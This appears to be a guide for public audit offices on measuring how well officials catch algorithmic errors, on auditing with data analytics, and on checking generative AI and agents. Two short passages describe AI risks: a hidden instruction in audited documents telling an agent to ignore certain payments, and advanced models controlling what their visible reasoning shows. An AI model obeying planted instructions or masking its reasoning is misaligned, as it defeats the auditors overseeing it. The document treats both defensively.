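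The auditor can measure that influence by comparing decisions made with and without the recommendation. One way is to hide the recommendation in a random selection of cases. Another is to have each official decide, see the recommendation and then decide again. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used the second design with people from the US Military Academy and the general public. They had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and then received a recommendation. This design shows who changed their mind. But people like to stay consistent with what they decided, so it may understate how much they would rely on a recommendation they saw before deciding. Hiding the recommendation avoids this problem but requires more cases, because each case yields only one decision.

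### Planting wrong recommendations

The most direct test of human review is to give officials recommendations that the auditor knows are wrong. The auditor should do this in a training copy of the system so that no real claimant loses money.

For the childcare supplement, the auditor could take 1,000 closed claims for which independent reviewers have established the right answer. In 50 claims from households that qualify, the auditor changes the recommendation to refusal but leaves the rest of the file unchanged, so a careful reader could find the mistake. Then 25 officials each decide 40 claims, including two with planted errors. They know that the exercise tests the review process but not which recommendations are wrong. The auditor plants few errors because if half the recommendations were wrong, the officials would soon notice and start checking everything.

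Suppose the officials accept 30 of the 50 planted errors, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 45% to 74%. That interval treats the 50 results as independent. If five officials had each seen ten errors, one careless person could have changed the result substantially, and the real uncertainty would be greater.

Some of those 30 households might have been refused even without a recommendation, because the claims were difficult. So the auditor gives the same 50 claims to other officials without a recommendation. If these officials wrongly refuse 12 (24%), the bad advice raised the rate of wrong refusals by 36 percentage points, or between about 18 and 54 points allowing for chance.

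The auditor also has to check how often officials reject correct recommendations. These officials rejected 40% of the planted errors. If they also rejected 40% of the correct recommendations to refuse, they can't tell good advice from bad, and their overrides are not a safeguard.

The result also helps to interpret the 98% agreement rate. If real errors are as hard to spot as the planted ones, and officials never reject a correct recommendation, the 200 overrides would be the 40% of errors that officials caught. The system would then have made about 500 errors, and officials would have missed 300 of them. Given the interval above, they could have missed anywhere from about 165 to 560. This estimate is rough because planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, and people probably take more care when they know that someone is testing them.

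The auditor should plant different kinds of error, because officials may spot a wrong name but miss an outdated income. Planting the same errors in claims from different groups can also show whether officials accept bad advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. If the agency then changes its procedure, for example by making officials enter the income from the payslips before they see the recommendation, the auditor can repeat the test with new claims. A fall from 30 accepted errors to 15 would be too large to attribute to chance.

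An agency could run such tests itself. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, argues that humans do not always monitor AI reliably and should have this role only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the specific case. Few agencies could meet that standard with an override rate alone.

Some agencies, such as DWP, avoid the problem by hiding the score from caseworkers. The campaign group Foxglove spent three years seeking details of DWP's algorithm, and its *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that the group could not prove that the algorithm makes any decisions on claims. Because caseworkers see no recommendation that an auditor could falsify, the auditor could instead put valid claims among the cases for review and count how many the caseworkers wrongly refuse.

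### How much officials rely on algorithms

The fault in Allegheny County was in effect an unintended planted-error test on real reports of child abuse and neglect. Staff on the county's hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, and it also labels the highest-risk cases as requiring investigation unless a supervisor agrees otherwise. De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

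The tool changed the decisions staff made. They investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, compared with 58% of similar cases before. But they didn't always follow the tool, investigating 66% of all the cases that displayed the label and 57% of those where the fault had produced it wrongly. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. The visits seemed to support these choices. Of the families investigated in that range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and only 15% of the others.

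This evidence is unusually realistic but limited. A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from what the model should have produced, and even the intended score could have been inaccurate for the family. Most of the errors were small. Staff could still see the original records, and many had learned to make these decisions before there was a score. Newer staff, or staff who see only a summary, might catch fewer errors. An auditor should therefore check whether officials have the underlying documents and record how long each official worked without the system.

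*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in another American child protection agency. For a random selection of reported families, in a sample of 4,681, teams of about five social workers could look up a score from 1 to 20 before deciding whether to investigate. They used it in at least 73% of those decisions.

Injury-related hospital admissions were 21% lower among children whose cases were reviewed with the tool, although teams with and without it investigated the same share of families overall. The teams with the tool did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Notes of their discussions suggest that having the score meant they didn't need to search through old files and could focus on what had recently changed in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate that these teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone,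 but they could not test this directly because letting the algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical.

The trial shows that an auditor shouldn't treat every departure from a recommendation as a failure to use the system properly. It measured whether a useful score helped, so it doesn't show how many wrong scores the teams would have caught.

In an experiment by the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI system. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. In the Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

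These professionals rejected the advice almost half the time, so they would look very independent if judged by their override rate, but their overrides didn't target the biased advice. That could be because bias is hard to see in a single case. A reviewer who sees one rejected applicant at a time can't tell that the system rejects women more often, but can see an outdated income in the file. Human review may therefore catch factual errors but miss bias, so an auditor who finds that officials catch most planted errors would still need the group comparisons from the previous section.

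### Reviews that SAIs have examined

In the Canadian audit of tax call centres, auditors rescored 51 calls that the agency's quality reviewers had already assessed. This measured how well the reviewers checked answers from staff rather than from AI. The same method would work on a sample of AI recommendations that officials have accepted.

The Dutch housing benefit algorithm also relies on officials, who review the applications it can't approve automatically. The summary by the Netherlands Court of Audit doesn't report how often those officials decide correctly. Because they don't see the automatic approvals, they can't catch any that are wrong. To find those errors, an auditor would have to sample the automatic payments as well as the officials' decisions.

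## Using data analytics in the audit office

Audit offices also use data analysis to look for errors in the accounts and programmes they audit, and must then defend their own results. An auditor with a copy of an agency's payment file can run the same test on every payment instead of drawing a sample. Hindustan Times' *CAG develops AI tools for audits, projects ready for pan-India launch* (2026) reports that access to digital systems now lets India's SAI "examine full sets of transactions".

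### What changes when auditors test every transaction

Suppose an audit office examines a benefits agency's ledger of 1,000,000 entries, 500 of which are wrong. A random sample of 300 entries has only a 14% chance of including any of the errors. The sample can still show that errors are rare, but it is a poor way to find them. A program that tests the whole ledger could find most of them in minutes.

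However, the program checks each entry less thoroughly than an auditor would. Auditors checking a sampled payment normally look at the invoice, the contract and proof of delivery, while a program usually has only the data in the file. Suppose the agency paid for 200 desks that never arrived. If the supplier is registered, the price is normal, the invoice number is unique and an official approved the payment, the entry passes every test, although an auditor who sampled it could have asked to see the desks.

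ASOSAI Journal, published by the Asian organisation of SAIs, claims that testing 100% of the data makes audits more accurate and auditors less likely to miss critical anomalies. That is reasonable for errors the tests can detect. Testing everything removes sampling uncertainty, but the data file may still be incomplete and the test may still give wrong answers.

### Five methods

Brazil's ALICE system uses several methods to screen public purchases. The CGU, the government's internal control body, created it in 2014 and gave it to the TCU, the country's SAI, in 2016 (Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira, *Alice*, 2022). Most of the detailed evidence about ALICE comes from the CGU.

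**Rule checks** apply a written condition to every record. For example, ALICE searches tender documents for wording that may restrict competition, such as a demand for a certificate that the law doesn't require. These checks are easy to explain and repeat, but they find only the problems that somebody thought of beforehand.

**Database matching** compares records that different bodies hold. According to *ALICE*, by Borges, Belga and colleagues, the CGU's version uses 46 databases, including lists of companies barred from public contracts. In India, each welfare programme keeps its own list of beneficiaries. INTOSAI Journal's *Transformation In Performance Audits* (2026) explains that auditors used to examine the programmes separately, so they could hardly see whether a household received the same benefit twice or was missing from every list. Matching in an audit office can confuse two people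 who share a name and a date of birth, just as the invented agency's record matcher can.

**Outlier detection** looks for values far from the usual ones. A common rule uses the quartiles, the two values that enclose the middle half of the data:

upper limit = upper quartile + 1.5 × (upper quartile − lower quartile)

If the middle half of past laptop prices lies between €850 and €950, the rule sets a limit of €1,100 and flags a laptop that cost €1,400, though it may simply be a better laptop. If all the suppliers had secretly agreed to charge €200 too much, the whole range would move up and no price would stand out, because an outlier test only compares prices with each other.

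ALICE 360, the TCU's newer version, uses the quartile rule among other methods. Mendonça, Ramos and colleagues describe in *ALICE360* how the system searches for past purchases with a similar meaning, has a language model check that they are comparable, and then tests the price. It returns "inconclusive" if it finds fewer than three comparable items. That minimum seems low, since three prices give little indication of the normal range.

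**Network analysis** looks for links between bidders. Du reports that India's SAI searched tenders for bidders with the same internet address, repeated cancellations and relationships that might indicate collusion. Brazil's competition authority has a similar tool, Cérebro, which also looks for companies that take turns winning and for similar wording in rival bids. *Estudo sobre a eficácia e a eficiência do uso da ferramenta Alice*, by Dantas and Martins, reports that a 2018 operation based on Cérebro's results identified suspicious behaviour by 13 companies and evidence of collusion in 50 tenders. A shared internet address justifies asking for more documents but not accusing anyone, because two honest companies may rent offices in the same building.

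**Image analysis** turns pictures into measurements. India's models measured tree height and canopy density, identified species and examined drainage patterns. A model that is accurate at sites staff can reach may be less accurate at sites they can't, for example because those sites are steeper or more thickly planted.

### From the question to a repeatable result

The auditor should start with a question that the data can answer, such as "Did the agency pay any supplier twice for the same invoice in 2025?" From that question, the auditor can work out which records to get and what would count as an error. A general search for anything odd in the ledger will always turn up unusual entries, but it gives the auditor no definition of an error to check them against.

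Agencies may hesitate to hand over whole databases. At an event described in IDI's *LOTA Talks 2025 on AI in the Audit Process* (2025), a senior Indian auditor recommended confidentiality agreements, security assessments and strict rules for handling data. IDI is the INTOSAI body that helps SAIs develop.

Before running any test, the auditor checks that the file is complete. Suppose the invented agency's accounts show payments to suppliers of €840 million, but the payments in the file add up to €826 million. The missing €14 million is one regional office's payments for December, which the export left out. Without this check, the auditor would have wrongly believed that the tests covered every payment, when they missed that office's payments for a month when many invoices arrive.

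Matching totals don't prove that the details are right. To test accuracy, the auditor picks entries from the file and compares them with the invoices. To test completeness, the auditor picks invoices and looks for them in the file, because starting only from the file would never reveal a missing payment.

The TCU follows a similar order in a survey of contracts in Brazil's nuclear sector. Its auditors explored the quality of the data and cross-checked them for warning signs, using a method set out in an appendix (TCU, 2026). Quality problems can be as mundane as inconsistent naming. According to the TCU, one of the main difficulties for ALICE is that public bodies use many different names for the same item. If a program can't match two names for the same medicine, it can't compare the prices listed under them.

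The auditor then chooses the settings. A test for double payments could flag payments that share a supplier, amount and invoice number, but it would miss a pair in which a clerk typed "INV-0042" once and "42" the second time. A looser test that ignored invoice numbers would catch that pair, but it would also flag every monthly rent payment. The auditor should try the settings on last year's data and settle on them before testing this year's. Trying ten versions and reporting only the most striking result would mislead readers.

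Suppose the chosen test flags 60 pairs of payments. These are exceptions, which the auditor still has to check against documents and discuss with the agency:

| Outcome of the invented follow-up | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The agency paid the same invoice twice | 22 |
| The payments were instalments under one contract | 30 |
| The agency had already recovered the second payment | 5 |
| The agency could not find the documents | 3 |

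The auditor reports 22 double payments that the agency had not recovered and three unresolved cases. They should also look for a common cause. If clerks had entered 19 of the 22 by hand while the payment system was down, the agency could fix the problem by checking manual entries.

Finally, another auditor must be able to repeat the work. The audit file should contain the code, the software version, the settings, a copy or digital fingerprint of the data, any records the auditor excluded and the reason for each decision about an exception. A colleague who runs the code on the same data should get the same 60 pairs. Methods that rely more on judgement also need a written standard. *Inovações na análise de preços do sistema ALICE* warns that without one, different auditors can reach different market prices for the same tender.

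The law may limit how long data can be kept, and therefore how long anyone can repeat an analysis. Britain's National Fraud Initiative matches data from public bodies but can keep it for only two years, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*. After that, anyone reviewing a match would probably have to rely on the code and the recorded results.

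### Why most alerts can be false

A search for double payments is narrow. Suppose the invented audit office also runs a machine-learning tool that looks for errors of any kind in the agency's ledger. It catches 90% of the wrong entries and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones:

| Invented ledger | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Sound entries | 9,995 | 989,505 | 999,500 |
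| All entries | 10,445 | 989,555 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4.3% of the flagged entries are wrong. The tool flags just 1% of sound entries, but there are about 2,000 sound entries for every wrong one, so these false alerts far outnumber the errors. If the base rate, the share of all entries in the ledger that are wrong, were 10% instead of 0.05%, the same tool would flag 90,000 wrong entries and 9,000 sound ones, and 91% of its alerts would be right. A supplier's figure for this percentage, called precision, is therefore of little use unless the auditor's data contain errors about as often as the supplier's test data did.

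Checking all the flagged entries at 15 minutes each would take about 2,600 hours. The office could use a stricter setting that, for example, catches 300 of the errors and flags only 0.1% of the sound entries. About 23% of its 1,300 alerts would be actual errors, but it would miss 200 errors instead of 50. Which setting is better depends partly on how much money the missed errors involve.

The office doesn't know that the tool missed 50 errors, so it checks 300 of the unflagged entries at random and finds no errors. By the rule used for the heating allowance, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the 989,555 unflagged entries, or about 9,900, are wrong. The sample is consistent with 50 missed errors or with several thousand, so the tool might have caught 90% of all errors or as few as 4%. To show that the tool missed no more than 500, the office would need to check about 5,900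 unflagged entries and find no errors.

The office ran a program on 1,000,000 entries and checked 10,745 of them, about 1%, against documents. Its report should give both numbers, because many readers will take "we tested every entry" to mean that the office verified the whole ledger.

### What Brazil has measured

Alebrahim (2026), an auditor at Kuwait's SAI, writes in *Digital Governance and Technological Innovation in Performance Audits* that analytics finds anomalies "with much higher accuracy" than audits based on documents. Testing that claim requires knowing how many alerts are correct and how many errors the tools miss. Brazil has some evidence on how many alerts are correct.

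Rocha and colleagues point out that ALICE evaluates every transaction and not only a sample. Their figures for 2021 also show how few of these a person examined:

| ALICE in 2021 | Number |
|---|---|
| Purchases the system screened | 139,566 |
| Purchases by bodies that the CGU audits | 35,461 |
| Alerts about those purchases | 4,528 |
| Alerts with a recorded analysis by an auditor | 646 |

Auditors recorded an analysis of 14% of the alerts, equivalent to less than 2% of purchases by bodies within the CGU's remit. Rocha and colleagues note that officials may have resolved other alerts informally. Without a record, nobody can count how many of those alerts were right.

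Dantas and Martins, both CGU auditors, counted the results of 17 alerts from 2021 about three state-owned technology and telecommunications companies. Auditors had checked all 17 and found only four (24%) valid, with one of those four still under review at the time. Even if the 17 had been a random sample, the true share could have been anywhere from 7% to 50%, and Dantas and Martins chose the companies partly because their data were easy to get. State-owned companies also follow a different procurement law, so ALICE's rules may suit them less well than they suit ministries.

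The alerts still seem to have been worth checking. The CGU recorded savings of R$18.4 million from three valid alerts, about as much as one of its auditors would earn in 60 years. But R$16.5 million of that came from a single tender, and the savings are the CGU's own estimate. The system may have improved since then. Borges and colleagues report that the CGU switches off the tests that perform worst and that false alarms have fallen, but they don't give a new rate.

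The TCU's figures for ALICE 360 look much better, partly because they measure something else. Mendonça and colleagues report a precision of 94.1% and an accuracy of 96.7% on a limited sample. Reviewers judged whether the purchases the system found were similar, which is only a step towards judging whether a price is too high. The system could find the right comparisons every time and still raise many false alarms about prices. Mendonça and colleagues plan to measure false alarms and recall in the next stage.

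TCU's *ALICE 360 V2* (2025), a presentation about a pilot with eight organisations, gives a "success rate" of 70–75% and calls it the best balance between value and cost. Later, the presentation gives 70–75% as the success rate for reading text from documents, some of which are poor scans. If both figures refer to the same thing, the rate shows how much of the material the system can read, and the unread documents are a gap in the data. The presentation also reports one TCU team's estimate that it now completes four investigations in the three hours it used to need for one. Inspectors in the state of Mato Grosso do Sul confirmed overpricing that the system had flagged, which is better evidence that it can find real problems.

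Claims about money saved vary even more. Rocha and colleagues report that public bodies suspended or cancelled tenders worth R$9.7 billion between 2019 and June 2022 after ALICE's alerts. OECD's *Robot Alice bid contract and notice analyser* repeats that figure but puts the financial benefits for 2019 to 2022 at R$1.3 billion, calculated with the CGU's own method. The difference makes sense because a body can correct a suspended tender and then proceed.

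The gap is harder to explain at the TCU. According to a study that Rocha and colleagues cite, the TCU counted R$3.8 billion in benefits from ALICE in 2019 alone. Menezes (2022) examined the TCU's cases from 2017 to 2020 and found that it had prevented R$291 million of possibly improper spending. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of a benefit. An SAI that publishes such a figure should state whether the figure is the value of the tenders it examined, the value of the tenders that others suspended or the money the government didn't spend.

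### What India, Kenya and Britain report

The accounts from the other three countries come mainly from the audit offices themselves. India's SAI has described what its models look for in tenders and satellite images, and is preparing to use its AI tools nationwide. Before doing so, it could give auditors a mix of flagged and unflagged tenders, without telling them which are which, and compare their conclusions with the tool's flags. That would measure both false alarms and missed cases.

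Kenya's pilot reviews a financial statement in three to five seconds. At five seconds each, 9,000 statements would take 12.5 hours, compared with 4,500 hours if each took an auditor half an hour. The actual saving depends on the tool's error rate. If it wrongly flagged 10% of the statements and auditors took half an hour to check each one, false alarms would take up 450 hours. The office would still save most of the time, but if the tool missed serious misstatements, the harm could far outweigh that saving.

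In Britain, the head of the NAO told INTOSAI's congress in 2025 that the office used machine-learning models to analyse fraud risk and commercial software to automate routine tests. Du's account mentions greater efficiency and time savings but doesn't give the models' error rates. The office's AI strategy, NAO (2026), describes the starting point in 2025 as "early but uneven adoption" and includes plans to start measuring cost, performance and benefits over the next few years. The fraud-risk models may be ahead of the rest of the office, but readers can't yet tell how well they work.

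NAO's *Transparency Report 2025-26* (2026) states that internal reviewers, using the same scope as the external reviewers, found that 19 of 25 NAO financial audits met the required standards. These results are a useful baseline, but to show whether the models help, the office would have to compare similar audits done with and without them.

### When the model chooses whom to audit

An audit office can also use analytics to decide where to send its staff. Rocha and colleagues report that auditors who tested the first version of ALICE worried it might direct them towards some tenders and away from others that had problems. They also feared that following up its alerts would take time from compulsory audits, including a programme that chose municipalities by lottery.

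A model trained on past findings can make the first problem worse. Suppose the invented audit office is responsible for 600 public bodies and can audit 60 a year. It has never audited 200 of the smaller bodies, so they have no findings, and the model rates small bodies as low-risk. Auditors who follow the model return to bodies they already know and find more errors there, which strengthens the same pattern in next year's model. The number of findings also depends on effort, so a hospital that gets 100 days of audit will probably look worse than an equally badly run college that gets ten.

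Thresholds can create similar blind spots. Organisations that use ALICE 360 can set a minimum value for the purchases it analyses, and the TCU's examples range from R$10,000 to R$1 million. A higher minimum saves money and reduces the number of alerts. But officials who learned that nobody looked at purchases below R$1 million could split a larger contract into smaller ones.

The best remedy is to choose part of the programme at random. The invented office could use the model to choose 48 bodies and draw the other 12 at random from the remaining 552. Suppose auditors find serious errors in 24 of the 48 (50%) and three of the 12 (25%). The model seems to do better than chance, but if the 25% rate held across the 552 bodies it did not select, about 138 of them would also have serious errors. With only 12 random audits, the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 57%. If the office drew 12 bodies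 a year for five years and found the same 25% among all 60, the range would narrow to between 15% and 38%, provided conditions had not changed much.

The random audits must be as thorough as the others, or the bodies that the model did not select will look better than they are. The office should also mark the random cases in its data, and developers should give them enough weight when training the next version to represent all the bodies they stand for. Otherwise, the model will still learn mostly from the bodies that earlier versions selected.

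Random audits will usually find fewer errors per day of work than audits of bodies the model chose, so managers may be tempted to drop them when staff are short. The office could instead shorten the random audits, as long as it also gave the same short audit to some of the bodies the model chose. It could then compare the two groups fairly and still find out what the model was missing.

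## Using generative AI and AI agents in the audit office

The analytics in the previous section flag records for an auditor to review. Generative AI produces text that an auditor can paste into a working paper or report, and an AI agent itself carries out several steps of the audit. Checking the output of these tools takes up some of the time they save, but without checks, mistakes are more likely to reach the published report.

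Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), wrote its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) for private audit firms, but much of it suits SAIs too. It lists five faults in the output of large language models, the kind of generative AI that produces text: invented information (often called hallucination), omissions, distorted meaning, faulty reasoning and inconsistency. An auditor can catch an invented fact by looking for it in the source. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in a summary shows what was left out.

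Auditors can also misuse a correct output. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool finds the leases in a set of contracts and summarises those sections. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the full contracts could overlook other obligations that belong in the accounts.

### Matching the check to the cost of a mistake

An office could set one level of checking for each tool, but staff can use the same tool for harmless work and for risky work. It seems better to sort the uses by what a mistake would cost:

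| Use | What a mistake could cost | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and translation | A clumsy or wrong sentence, which the author can often spot | The author reads the text and compares every name, number and recommendation with the evidence |
| Searching documents | A relevant document that nobody reads | Auditors open the passages found and test whether the search finds documents they already know |
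| Extracting facts that become evidence | A wrong figure in a finding | Auditors check random samples of what the tool found and of what it passed over |
| Running audit procedures | A wrong conclusion about a whole account or programme | The office tests the tool before use, logs each step and has an auditor review the work at fixed points |

To test a search, the auditor can list 20 relevant documents before running it. If the search finds 17 of them, it may be missing about 15% of the relevant documents, though with only 20 documents listed, the true share could be from 3% to 38%.

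Using AI to write interview minutes belongs further down the table than other drafting if a finding relies on what an official said, because the minutes are then evidence. The European Court of Auditors' *Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2030* reports that staff at the court, the EU's external auditor, often ask how to produce minutes of meetings and interviews with AI. If the tool changes "we usually test new versions" to "we test new versions", the auditor could wrongly conclude that a control works. Someone who attended the interview should therefore check the minutes, and the official should confirm them.

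Unchecked AI output can be acceptable if readers know it is unchecked and can easily find the original. The web version of the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), on how audit firms approve automated tools, carries a warning that an AI tool converted it from a PDF and that no human verified the result. Anyone who needs the exact wording can open the PDF.

Some organisations prefer a single rule. IDI (2026) requires its staff to review and validate every AI output before using it and enter confidential information only into approved tools. It also advises them to consider honestly whether they could detect an error. For example, even a careful reviewer can't validate a translation from Portuguese if they don't read the language.

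### Checking facts from 5,000 contracts

Suppose the invented audit office wants to know how many of the benefits agency's 5,000 contracts let the supplier raise prices automatically. A generative model reads each contract and outputs yes or no, with the page number for each yes. It outputs yes for 400 contracts.

Auditors read 100 of those 400, chosen at random, and find that 92 do contain such a clause. They then read 200 of the other 4,600 and find six with a clause that the model missed:

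| Model's answer | Contracts | Contracts checked | Clause found by auditors | Estimated contracts with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 400 | 100 | 92 | 368 |
| No | 4,600 | 200 | 6 | 138 |
| All | 5,000 | 300 | 98 | 506 |

The model's precision is 92%. Its recall, the share of all contracts with the clause that it found, is much lower:

recall = 368 / (368 + 138) = 73%

An estimate based on only six cases is imprecise. With 95% confidence, the model missed the clause in 1.1% to 6.4% of the 4,600 contracts, or about 50 to 295 of them. Recall could therefore be from roughly 56% to 88%, before allowing for the smaller uncertainty in the first sample.

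If the auditors had checked only the 400 positive answers, they would have missed most of the model's errors. Removing all of the roughly 32 wrong answers would have left them reporting 368 contracts, when the true number is probably about 500. Only 3% of the model's negative answers are wrong, but there are so many of them that they contain over four times as many errors as the positive answers.

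Auditors will be tempted to skip the negative answers because they take longer to check. A positive answer comes with a page number, so checking it might take two minutes. To check a negative answer, the auditor has to read the whole contract, which might take 12 minutes. At those rates, the sample of positive answers takes about three hours and the sample of negative answers about 40. That is still far less than the 1,000 hours it would take to read all 5,000 contracts.

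The office can also look for missed clauses with less work. Suppose a plain word search for "index" and "adjust" picks out 350 of the 4,600 contracts, and auditors find 110 clauses by reading the passages around those words. They then read a random 200 of the remaining 4,250 contracts and find one more clause. Up to about 117 of those 4,250 contracts could still contain one, so the model and the word search together have found at least about 80% of all the clauses.

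The FRC's guidance includes a similar example, in which a model reads contracts for signs that a company may have recorded revenue wrongly and gives each contract a risk score. Auditors test the contracts that score above a threshold. By default, nobody reviews the model's classification of each contract. The audit firm relies mainly on tests it ran before releasing the tool, and passages classified with low confidence are referred to an auditor.

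That is reasonable if the contracts in an audit resemble those in the tests. If the audited contracts are older or poorly scanned, the model may miss more. The guidance tells auditors to watch for signs of risk in contracts the tool did not select, but they do this while testing the selected ones. An SAI could add a small random sample of unselected contracts to each audit, as in the invented example.

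### Why a second run can give a different answer

Generative models commonly choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Lowering the temperature makes the answers more alike but not more accurate, since the model can repeat the same mistake every time.

The result can also change if the supplier updates the model or the auditor words the question slightly differently. If the tool first searches a collection for relevant passages, adding documents to the collection can change which passages the model receives.

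To find out how much the answers vary, an office can test the model on cases its auditors have already solved. Suppose the office asks about 100 contracts whose right answers it knows, and does this five times with slightly different wording. The model gets 96 contracts right in each run but only 90 right in all five.

Of the two scores, the single-run score better predicts how many errors one run will contain. The consistency score shows that some answers are likely to change if a colleague repeats the work, perhaps with slightly different wording. The FRC notes that some models are more consistent than others, so an office could also use such a test to choose a model.

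An office can use inconsistent answers to find doubtful cases. If it runs the contract question three times and the answers differ for 150 of the 5,000 contracts, auditors can read those 150 first. But the model may have missed the same clause all three times in some of the other 4,850, so the office still needs the random samples. The FRC suggests using different models as well as repeated runs, because different models may have different weaknesses.

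### What the working papers should contain

A colleague may be unable to reproduce a generative model's output, particularly after the supplier has withdrawn the old version, so the working papers have to preserve what the model produced at the time. The FRC's *AI in Audit* confirms that automated tools that use AI need documentation on the audit file. For the invented contract review, the file might contain:

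| Record | Entry in the invented case | What a later reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, settings and date of the run | See whether an update could explain a different result |
| Instructions | The full text, including the definition of an automatic price rise | Judge whether the definition was too narrow |
| Sources | A list of the 5,000 contracts, with a digital fingerprint of each file | Confirm that the contracts are the same ones |
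| Output | All 5,000 answers and page numbers, before any correction | Draw a new sample and check it |
| Check | How the auditors drew the two samples, and the result for each of the 300 contracts | Recalculate the 73% |
| People | Who ran the model, who checked the answers and who settled disagreements | Ask them about doubtful cases |

The office should also keep the negative answers on file, because a reviewer could not draw the second sample with only the 400 positive ones.

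The file should also record earlier attempts. Suppose the team's first instructions produced 650 positive answers, and the team then narrowed the definition, so that 250 contracts dropped out in the second run. The change may have been right, but a reviewer who sees only the second run can't ask why those contracts were excluded.

Auditors can keep some of the documentation for an AI tool centrally instead of on each audit's file. In the FRC's contract example, the auditor records on the file the use of the tool, why it was suitable, which contracts it selected, the risk signs in each and the tests that followed. The firm keeps the rest centrally, so each team doesn't have to document the same tool again. The file needs to identify the tool's version, or a reviewer may look up the tests of a different version.

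GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) goes further in one respect. It requires staff not only to review AI-generated content that informs an audit and ground it in verifiable sources, but also to disclose it. GAO also plans a framework for documenting the data sources behind each use of AI, how the data was transformed and any supplier's system involved. This documentation will be compulsory for AI that informs published findings. GAO rates its work on data and infrastructure, which includes this framework, as "foundational", the lowest of its three maturity levels.

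Some models also display their reasoning before they answer, and the FRC suggests that this can help auditors interpret an output. But the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows, so the displayed reasoning can't serve as the audit trail. Auditors can instead rely on records made outside the model, such as a log of the documents the model opened and the calculations it ran.

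### Letting an agent run the procedure

Such a log is central to a design from the Swiss Federal Audit Office, described in *Building a Future Digital Audit Workforce* (Willig and Schreyer, 2026). The design builds on analysis programs that auditors already use, such as routines that extract ledger entries or look for anomalies. At present, an auditor chooses and runs each program. Under the design, the auditor gives an agent a task, and the agent chooses the programs and runs them in order.

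The office first approves a set of tools for the agent. A standard interface, such as the Model Context Protocol, lets the agent list the available tools, call one and receive the result, so the office doesn't need a separate connection for each tool and can reuse the tools in other audits.

The agent gets only the access it needs for its task, a principle known as least privilege. For example, an agent looking for odd payments might need to read a copy of the ledger but not to change the ledger or send emails. Restricting access limits the harm if a document from the audited body contains text that misleads the agent, such as a hidden instruction to ignore certain payments.

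The system can log each tool call, and someone independent should review the agent's activity. An auditor then evaluates the results and decides what to conclude.

*Building a Future Digital Audit Workforce* gives an example, with illustrative figures, in which an auditor asks an AI agent for suspicious entries in one quarter's ledger. The agent extracts 15,420 entries, a second tool finds 127 anomalies and a third marks 23 of them as high risk. The auditor receives only those 23, so the office would need to check samples of both the other 104 anomalies and the 15,293 unflagged entries.

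The auditor also has to know that 15,420 is the right number of entries. Suppose the invented audit office's agent selects entries by the date a clerk typed them in. The log records this setting but doesn't flag it as a mistake, so an auditor has to read it with the audit question in mind to notice that September invoices typed in during October are missing. Comparing the total with the accounts before the agent continues would catch the error sooner.

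Early checks matter because later steps build on earlier ones and, as the first section showed, small error rates add up. The FRC also warns that an agent's goal can drift during a long task. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the system may repeatedly shorten its notes, and the instruction "check payments and refunds" could become "check payments". The FRC's remedies include keeping a record of the goal and the main intermediate results, and having a person approve the work at set points.

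Willig and Schreyer recommend starting with one well-defined tool, such as document search, adding others as auditors gain experience, and only later letting the agent run a whole chain of tools. They describe the Swiss office's own work as "early experiments".

*Preparing for a Digital Audit Workforce* (Willig and Schreyer, 2026) cites an estimate by the "Big Four" accounting firms that agents will contribute 20% to 30% of a typical financial audit by 2029. These firms compete in the market for such tools, so they have a reason to be optimistic. The estimate also doesn't cover how well agents will do the work.

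### What audit offices have done so far

Sweden's SAI started with an ordinary AI office assistant rather than an agent. In *From Mystery to Practice* (Gellerbrant Hagberg, 2026), the country's auditor general describes six months of using Microsoft Copilot throughout the office, most extensively in performance audits. The office chose to use existing secure tools, learn more from practice than from theory, and encourage staff to experiment in their daily work.

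Gellerbrant Hagberg concludes that the real change is more in how employees think than in the technology. This is useful to an office whose staff find AI intimidating, but an office deciding how much to check the assistant's answers would also need to know how often they were wrong.

GAO publishes a list of its own AI uses. In March 2026 the list had ten entries: five in operation, one late-stage prototype, two early-stage prototypes and two ideas under exploration. The five in operation do fairly narrow jobs, such as grouping public comments by theme or turning documents into tables that a computer can analyse. A general assistant for staff was still a late-stage prototype, although GAO had begun deploying a language model for such purposes by early 2024.

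One of the five tools finds laws that require GAO to carry out an audit. If it flags a law by mistake, someone spends a few minutes reading it, but if it misses one, GAO could fail to do an audit that Congress ordered. Recall therefore matters more than precision for this tool, and GAO could measure its recall on past laws whose audit requirements it already knows. The public list gives each tool's potential benefits but no error rates.

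About half of the staff at the European Court of Auditors had a general-purpose AI tool by November 2025, and the court planned to give one to all staff by early 2026. In a pilot, it used AI to help complete audit checklists and found that rephrasing the questions would considerably improve the answers. For example, "Did the agency publish the tender on time, and was the delay justified?" requires both a date and a judgement. If the question were split, AI could find the date and the auditor could make the judgement. This would fit the court's plan to group checklist parts so that AI and auditors can share the work.

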